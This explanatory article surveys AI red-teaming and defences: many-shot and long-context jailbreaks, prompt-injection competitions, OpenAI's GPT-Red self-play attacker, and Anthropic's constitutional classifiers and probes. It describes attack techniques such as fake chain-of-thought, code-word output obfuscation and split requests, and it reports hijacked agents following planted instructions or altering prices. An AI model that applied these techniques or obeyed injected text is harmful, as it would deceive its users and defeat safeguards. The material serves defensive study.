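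Perhaps the warning worked because part of it came after the bad examples, just before the model replied. The result is impressive for such a simple measure, and shorter attacks showed a similar trend. But 2% is the success rate of a fixed attack on one category of request, and an attacker who knew about the warning could look for a way around it. The researchers also left open how much the warning would interfere with legitimate long prompts.

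Anthropic had no complete solution when it published the research on 2 April 2024. In the accompanying post, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), it said it had already briefed other AI developers and added some protections to its own systems. It published because the attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon, and because it wanted more people working on defences. It also argued that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks. That argument would be much harder to make about a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity.

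### Whether the examples or the length does the damage

According to Anil and colleagues, the attack works because the model copies the bad behaviour in the examples. Kim and colleagues challenged this. They varied the material that filled the context window in three families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They measured how often the models complied with 50 clearly harmful requests, using GPT-4o to judge the responses.

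In one experiment, researchers filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack success rate mostly followed the length of the prompt rather than the number of examples, and it rose sharply near the maximum length. This suggests that copying the examples doesn't fully explain the attack. The topic of the examples also made little difference. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better. Ordinary prose and even meaningless filler text could weaken the models' refusals.

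Kim and colleagues concluded that length is the main factor and that models handle long inputs badly in general. They think the model slips into answering whatever comes next, rather than learning from the examples to be harmful. The explanation affects the choice of defence. A filter that looks for long runs of harmful examples makes sense if the model is copying them, but it would miss a prompt padded with harmless text.

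The evidence doesn't settle whether length itself is the cause. Most of the experiments opened with an instruction that the researchers class as malicious. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length, so the filler was usually strengthening another attack. "Length" is also a slightly misleading name for the cause, because longer prompts did not always work better. With malicious instructions, the success rate peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew and recovered near the limit.

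In the earlier study, examples of discrimination didn't get models to help with deception, but examples from a mixture of topics did. Length alone can't easily explain that difference either. Kim and colleagues found no such benefit from variety, and suggest this may be because they used public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new examples that the models could not have seen in training.

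One of their own results may help reconcile the two accounts. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Harmful examples made this version more vulnerable and harmless ones had little effect, as the copying explanation predicts. After the instruction training, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Perhaps that training suppressed the copying but left a separate weakness in how the model handles long inputs. If so, longer windows opened two classes of attack, and testing for one would reveal little about the other.

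### Long tasks and divided attacks

In 2024, an attacker had to fill the window on purpose. An AI agent now does this in the course of its work, as it reads files, runs commands and collects the results. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested how that affects refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents with simulated tools receive harmful tasks of several steps, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The table shows what happened with random padding, which contained no attack:

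| Model | Stated window | Refusals as the padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80%, to 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high |

The paper reports Grok 4 Fast's final refusal rate inconsistently, as about 10% in the abstract and as half the original rate in the results. Either is a big drop, but an attacker would have gained little, because at 200,000 tokens the model could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals, and confusion may make a model refuse more often without making it safer.

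A few refusals also came after the agent had begun the task. By then, an agent may already have gathered information or used a tool, whereas a late refusal hardly matters in a chat because it just ends the exchange.

These are 2025 models, and the loss of ability that protected users from Grok 4 Fast may not occur in newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked in long agent tasks, and GPT-5.6 seemed to keep its skills during the attack. As models get better at long tasks, an attacker who weakens their refusals with a long prompt is more likely to get useful output.

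An attacker can also split a harmful project across several conversations, so that no single context window contains the pattern that should make the model refuse. Training the model to handle long prompts doesn't help with this. For Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations and gave its monitoring systems a wider view of users it considers high-risk.

OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including over "longer trajectories" (a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in an agent's work). In one set of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI considers this promising because these attackers were quite different from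 those it had used in training.

The improvement is probably real, but the overview gives no figures for how Astra's resistance changes with context length. A conversation of several turns may also be far shorter than a day's work by an agent. A curve like the one Anil and colleagues drew would be more informative than a single refusal rate, because it would show whether OpenAI had made resistance fall more slowly as the context grows or had only made it start higher.

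### Why each new feature needs its own search

Anthropic concluded from many-shot jailbreaking that "even positive, innocuous-seeming improvements" to a model can have unforeseen consequences. Existing tests often miss them. If a developer had extended Claude 2.0's context window and rerun only the short version of the attack, with five examples, the attack would have failed as before. The developer could then have judged the model safe, because the weakness appeared only in prompts too long for the old window.

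Features other than long context also make new attacks possible. If a model accepts images, an attacker can split a forbidden request between text and a picture, so OpenAI tests such combinations separately. A model that uses tools reads web pages and files written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of injections hidden in outside material. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such attacks, used a different set of injections and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

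Agents that can find and message one another are a more recent example. OpenAI built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task comes across a message board with instructions to misbehave, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials. Astra sometimes used the board but never followed the instructions. The test drew on what OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face incident, so in this case the harm came before OpenAI searched for the attack. OpenAI also acknowledges that its measurements leave out communication between agents working for the same user, which it had noticed in internal testing.

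Earlier models summarised their work during long sessions. With Astra, OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent, a new way to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills up. If an agent can retrieve old material, the size of the window no longer limits how much text can influence it over a whole task. Defences that rely on the attacker running out of room would then need retesting, as would defences that check text only when it first arrives.

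Testers can't examine every combination of features, since even ten features form 45 pairs. Attacks can also involve ordinary software flaws. In 2025, US government testers found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that combined such flaws with AI agent hijacking. Testers could sensibly start with features that let in text from strangers, store it or allow the model to act on it, since these give an attacker the most opportunities.

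New features can also arrive without a new model. On 29 September 2026, almost four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A red team that had tested Astra only as a chatbot and a coding agent would have had no reason to try attacks that require an agent to run continuously.

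## How testers search for attacks nobody has seen yet

Rerunning known attacks shows whether old repairs still hold, but it can't uncover new attacks. Most lists of known attacks consist of static attacks, which testers apply without adjusting them to the system. A determined attacker uses adaptive attacks, revising each attempt based on how the defence responded to the last. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

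In a small experiment, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, tested a guardrail, a filter that screens requests before they reach a model. It blocked 96% of a sample of prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests. But an AI attacker that could keep revising its prompts at first got past the guardrail on every one of its harmful goals. A developer who had run only the public benchmark would have thought the guardrail nearly perfect.

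### Starting from the attacker and the feature

Threat modelling can begin before anyone has written an attack. Testers start with a description of the product and its likely attackers, and end with a list of things to try. To find new attacks, Wang and colleagues propose that testers ask detailed questions about who might attack and how. Is the attacker the user, or someone whose web page the model will read? Do the attackers know which model they are attacking? How much computing power do they have, and can they keep probing without losing their account?

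Which attacks are worth testing depends partly on what access attackers will have to the model. An attack that needs unlimited, openly harmful queries isn't realistic against a hosted chatbot, because the company can ban the user. If attackers can download the model, testers should assume they will fine-tune it, which is usually enough to break its safeguards even without a clever prompt.

Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole products, one feature at a time:

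- A voice assistant has a chatbot's weaknesses, but tone, accent and background noise also offer new ways to disguise a request. Testers who simply convert old text attacks into synthetic speech would miss these.
- A video generator can turn an innocuous opening scene into a violent one, so a filter that checks the prompt or a single frame may see nothing wrong.
- An agent can cause harm by combining two safe actions. It may be fine to save a sensitive image and fine to send email, but not to email that image to a stranger.

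Testers who thought this way could have predicted many-shot jailbreaking by asking what an attacker would put in a longer context window, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Threat modelling is limited by the imagination of the people doing it. Wang and colleagues accept that a safety specification can't cover threats that didn't exist when it was written, and they advise testers to look for harms outside it too.

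Teams can also think too narrowly about who causes the harm. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* includes ordinary users with no bad intentions as possible "actors" in a threat model. Even that definition would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where the attackers were AI agents.

### Letting people explore

Testers can also give many people access to a model and an incentive to break it, as public competitions have done since at least 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which 2,800 people wrote 600,000 prompts. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) covers a contest in which teams first built defences and then attacked one another's.

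Later contests moved from chatbots to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect prompt injections, which the attacker hides in outside material such as a log file, worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat.

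Dziemian and colleagues then made the task harder by requiring the agent to carry out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user a final reply with no sign that anything had gone wrong. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

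The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This is weak evidence that participants kept coming up with new ideas, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. An old attack with one word changed counted as another success.

The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63, all written by one participant. They presented the conversation as a simulation with a false control panel, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three largest groups also came from a single participant. Competitions seem to find new techniques mainly by attracting a few inventive people, and having many participants makes it more likely that such people take part.

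The organisers have kept the contest going. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan used its *Latest News* to announce a challenge with $300,000 in prizes. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, helped analyse the competition. It explains on the website of its parent agency, NIST, that such events are a chance to study what dedicated attackers can find once models resist known static attacks.

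Competitions also miss some kinds of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues fixed the scenarios and the harmful actions in advance and let the agent respond only once to each attack. Participants could invent new ways to reach a given goal, but they could not discover that the real danger was a different goal, or find an attack that unfolds over several days.

### How instructions shape what testers find

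The organisers' instructions also narrow the search. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (November 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some organisers just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others gave instructions hundreds of words long.

The researchers then tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The broadest instructions might name only physical harm, while the narrowest named one specific way of causing it. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812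 gave usable results. Everything else about the attacker stayed the same.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly, in between, or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

More specific instructions made attacks less successful for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most specific ones worked best for psychological harm, a difference the averages don't show. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and about 5% of the time with narrower ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm makes the model refuse, while a broad request is more likely to get through.

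The effects are real but modest. In the researchers' statistical model, the four features in the table together explain only about 6% of the variation in results. The findings about examples and definitions are less certain than the rest. Each set of instructions either had examples or didn't, and there were only five sets, so some other difference between them could explain the results. The attackers were AI agents following instructions written for people, so human testers might respond differently.

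The choice of harm probably matters more than the wording when testers look for new attacks. Switching from one kind of harm to another changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching the target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that organisers largely decide a red team's coverage in advance, and that an exercise can't rule out harms it didn't test for. It would make sense to give teams different instructions, some of them deliberately vague. The study doesn't test that directly, since it measured how often attacks worked and not how many distinct weaknesses they revealed.

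### Training a model to attack

Automated attackers generally find more failures the longer they search. In *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the average success rate rose from about 9% with one attempt to 56% with 120, and to 72% when the attacker also learned from its results as it searched.

Searches that produce many attacks have often produced little variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier methods could produce diverse attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. Their method first generated a varied list of goals, then looked for attacks that would achieve them.

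OpenAI has since tried to solve the problem by making the target change. On 15 July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced an internal model trained to find prompt injections. In the research paper of the same name, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call its training the largest documented safety training run for a language model, using about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

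GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and its opponents train at the same time. People first built a large set of realistic scenarios. Each specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red then sent an attack, saw how the defending model responded and tried again. It was rewarded for causing a genuine failure. The defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't earn the reward by simply refusing the task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI used a varied group of defenders, which presumably made it harder for GPT-Red to rely on the quirks of one opponent.

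By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also worked outside its training scenarios. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

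OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people, using its own copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human participants in 13%. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition partway through and received fewer attempts than any other model, and the participants divided their time among anonymous targets. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side. GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but the figures probably overstate its lead over people given as much time to work on one model.

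### Using the attacker to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material. Human testers can find good attacks, but not nearly as many, or as varied, as a model needs to learn to resist them. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's weaker predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.3, and it used the finished version to generate prompt injections while training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers benefit from the defence without getting access to the attacking model.

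GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect injections in developer tools and browsers. OpenAI found no loss of general ability, including on tests for needless refusals.

GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate against Sol is the least informative of these numbers, because Sol was trained with the help of GPT-Red's attacks. Only the test environments were new. Gray Swan's indirect injections got past Sol an estimated 27% of the time in up to 15 attempts. Spread evenly over 15 independent attempts, that would be about 2% per attempt, or forty times GPT-Red's rate. The two tests differ in too many ways for the ratio to mean much, but GPT-Red's low success rate clearly doesn't guarantee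 that other attackers will fail.

### When attackers and defenders improve together

Several research groups have tried similar contests on a smaller scale, partly because training one side alone tends to work poorly. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) reports that an attacker trained alone can end up repeating a few patterns, while a defender trained alone can overfit to the attacks it has seen. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained both sides together and found that letting them plan in private made the attacks more varied.

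Huang and colleagues' RvB (Red Team vs. Blue Team) changes only the defences, without training the AI models on either side. In the jailbreak experiment, the red team's models had up to 30 attempts at each harmful request. The blue team's model studied the attacks that had worked, wrote more general rules for the guardrail, and checked them against harmless requests to limit false positives. The red team then attacked again.

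Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests on which the guardrail resisted the attacker rose from 0% to 45%, though the attacker still succeeded on the other 55% in the final round. Successful attacks took an average of 11.09 attempts by then, up from 1.50. Later versions of the guardrail also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the new rules hadn't simply replaced the old ones. The most expensive round would have cost about $4.31 at commercial prices.

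In a second experiment, the red team attacked and the blue team defended one web application with ten known flaws. By the fifth round, the blue team was fixing 90% of them. A comparison system without the adversarial loop stopped attacks by breaking the application in as many as 60% of cases, whereas RvB never did. The red team reported exactly what was wrong, so the blue team had less reason to make drastic changes. Avoiding such breakage may be the more useful result for frontier developers, who have a similar problem with safeguards that block too much.

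But the jailbreak gains may not carry over to frontier systems. The target was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model that Huang and colleagues chose because its weak safeguards made the guardrail's progress easier to see. Many of the attacks the guardrail learned to block might never have worked on a better-protected model. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much larger model from the same family, also worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, although there were only 44 such attacks.

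A loop like RvB also needs successful attacks to learn from. Weak targets provide plenty, but successful attacks on a frontier system may be so rare that the defender learns little from each round. GPT-Red suggests that a developer can overcome this with a much stronger attacker and a great deal of computing power, which would cost far more than $4.31 a round.

### New classes, or new members of old ones

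OpenAI claims that an early version of GPT-Red found a "novel class" of attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought. The attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so the model treats a false conclusion as one it has already checked. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that members of the team told MIT Technology Review they had never seen this class before.

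Human attackers were using this idea well before OpenAI trained GPT-Red's predecessors in the six months before July 2026. Zou and colleagues listed "Faux Reasoning" among the common strategies in the spring 2025 contest, and described it as text that mimics a model's internal reasoning so that the model treats a request as one it has already approved. Dziemian and colleagues even called the strategy "Fake Chain of Thought", and ranked it the most effective of the 27 in their competition. OpenAI used that competition to compare GPT-Red with people, and one of its researchers, Xiangyu Qi, is an author of both papers.

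GPT-Red may well have reached the idea independently, and it seems to have made the attack far more reliable. Human attempts that used the strategy succeeded only 4.3% of the time, though that figure covers many models and includes clumsy attempts. Dziemian and colleagues had also switched off reasoning in most of the models, and weren't sure the strategy would work with it on. A more reliable attack is valuable to a blue team, which can't train a model on one that hardly ever works, but it isn't a new class of attack.

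Some better evidence suggests that automated attackers can go beyond the attacks they learned in training. GPT-Red succeeded in scenarios and against agents that were not part of its training, and OpenAI reports that further self-play has continued to find new threats to existing models. However, OpenAI names only one new class of attack in its announcement, and GPT-Red may have succeeded in unfamiliar settings by using old kinds of attack.

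The design of these systems also limits what they can discover. People decided what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success, so it could not earn a reward for finding a danger outside those scenarios. It probably would not have found CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined agent hijacking with ordinary software flaws. More computing doesn't remove this limit, and AISI kept breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards despite OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of automated search.

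Whether an attack counts as new depends partly on how broadly one defines a class of attacks. Fake reasoning and fake developer instructions look like different techniques, but both exploit a model's difficulty in identifying who wrote a piece of text. If they count as one class, even the human competitors mostly found new variants of an old class. The runners-up in Dziemian and colleagues' ranking were forms of social engineering that researchers had been discussing for years.

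The evidence so far suggests that automated attackers are very good at finding new attacks, but mostly within known classes. A fairer test of whether they can find new classes would be to train an attacker only on material from before people discovered a recent class, then see whether it finds that class by itself. GPT-Red's fake reasoning technique doesn't prove that they can, because descriptions of it were already public and the model may have learned about it from them.

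## How defenders turn discovered attacks into broader defences

A blue team can repair a flaw narrowly, by blocking the reported attack, or broadly, by changing whatever made the attack possible. Narrow repairs are quicker, but an attacker can often get round them with a small change. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a repair of each kind. Government testers found that false assurances added to a text could get it past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way Anthropic's detection methods missed, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness.

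Before building a broader defence, the blue team reproduces the attack and measures how often it works. The team then identifies which property of the system the attack exploits, generates variants, uses them to retrain or rebuild a safeguard, and counts how many harmless requests the new version blocks. It then adds the attack to its regression tests. The choice of which layer to change matters because each layer fails differently.

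### Training classifiers from written rules

In January 2025, Anthropic published a method for building safety classifiers that a blue team can update quickly. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

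The researchers use the rules to generate training data. A helpful-only model, which lacks the usual refusals, writes requests covering every category, along with harmless and harmful replies. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it write new attacks, including long ones and ones that unfold over several turns. Finally, they add harmless text from contractors. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate fresh examples without waiting for real attacks. The rules about harmless content are also essential because they limit how much legitimate chemistry the classifiers block.

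Anthropic used this data to train two classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's output. The output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. This lets users see answers as the model writes them, but the start of a harmful answer may reach the user before the classifier has enough evidence to stop it.

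### The bounty and the version that came after it

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a best estimate of 4,720.

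None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report had looked like a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the product, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

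The best attacks mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to contain enough of the terms the grader checked for. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking.

This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, with many more rules about harmless content and a smaller, cheaper model as the classifier. They tested it on automated attacks about chemical weapons, including techniques they had kept out of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled, and the classifiers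 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

These results belong to different systems, though people often quote them together. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the practical version faced only automated tests. The 0.38-point increase is an average over all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with chemistry. The researchers found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. A bounty programme eventually produced one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma and colleagues report no such success, so the jailbreak presumably came from a later round.

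### One attack followed through its repair

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design itself. Suppose a reader and the library's chatbot agree that "the teapot" will stand for the butler. When the reader asks who committed the murder, the chatbot replies that the teapot did it. A classifier that checks only the reply would not detect that it reveals the murderer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call this output obfuscation. They also describe reconstruction attacks, which scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. Attackers often combined the two.

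The researchers first measured how much two of these combined attacks impaired Claude Opus 4 when it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other, so an attacker would have got much worse answers than an ordinary user. But the gap between the two results made the researchers worry that someone could find a third attack that reduced accuracy less.

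The attacks worked because Anthropic had split the checking between an input classifier, which checked only the request, and an output classifier, which checked only the reply. Training on more examples of coded language would probably not have been enough to stop them, because Sharma and colleagues had already trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. An ordinary input classifier worked well in this role without special training once it also received the reply, so the improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more of the conversation.

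The researchers set both designs to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that neither could look more robust simply by blocking more of everything. Human red-teamers then tried to get both systems to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, which is less than half the rate. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the new design did so, and it took 100 hours.

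The researchers then used the recorded attacks to test later classifiers, keeping about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. This separation matters because a classifier may recognise an attack it was trained on and still miss a similar one. But they cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the set provides little evidence about the long-context attacks that Anil and colleagues studied.

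Regression tests of this kind mainly protect against old flaws coming back. OpenAI's work on Astra showed that they don't replace a search for new attacks.

### Making the repair cheap enough to use

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because a flag leads only to a second check.

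They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses work the model has already done. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher z_t means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

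Training the probe is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score. Tokens with low scores then hardly affect the training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a large penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

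In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Most of the saving comes from replacing the small classifier, which checked every exchange and used about 77% of the cascade's compute, with the probe, which uses almost none. The second stage also receives only about half as many exchanges as before, so the finished system uses roughly an eighth of the cascade's compute.

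The combination also resisted recorded attacks better than either part alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's than the two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. If an attack gets past either the probe or the large classifier, the other is therefore more likely to catch it.

Probes also have weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the human red-teamers attacked the combined system, and the researchers tested the probe alone only on recorded attacks.

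The table compares the four systems. "Old pair" means a newer implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | Running cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

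The extra computing needed fell sharply. Anthropic says the finished system adds about 1% to the computing used to run Claude Opus 4.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the bounty rules also changed between some of the tests. The new design is probably stronger because it closes a known gap, but one vulnerability is too little data to show how much stronger.

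Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty testers also found none for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The failure to find one for the final system is therefore less reassuring.

Anthropic also describes the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement. The improvement is about a third when measured against the newer version of the old pair, which refused 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. All these rates are low, but they are averages over ordinary traffic, and a working chemist could be refused much more often.

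### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

However good a classifier is, its developer still has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

- *Prohibited use* includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, where attackers gain far more than defenders.
- *High-risk dual use* includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits, which both criminals and security professionals do.
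- *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning systems that are open to the public and finding flaws that other models can already find.
- *Benign use* includes debugging, installing security updates and analysing logs.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories. As a safety margin, they also block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

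If the blocked zone extends well beyond the dangerous requests, an attacker who gets slightly past its edge still reaches nothing of much use. Anthropic calls a jailbreak *minor* if it gets a blocked request through, but usually only one from inside this margin, such as a routine security check. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor, including the one from Amazon.

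This reasoning works best for attacks that make a request look slightly safer than it is. A good enough disguise could make a dangerous request look unrelated to security, which would take it past the whole margin at once. The margin therefore protects least against the jailbreaks that Anthropic fears most. But it makes the many small bypasses less urgent, which gives the blue team more time for the serious ones.

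Broader defences also restrict legitimate users. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and exploit writing for everyone on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit these uses to known defenders. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* calls the overall approach aggressive but finds the caution understandable given the underlying model's hacking ability.

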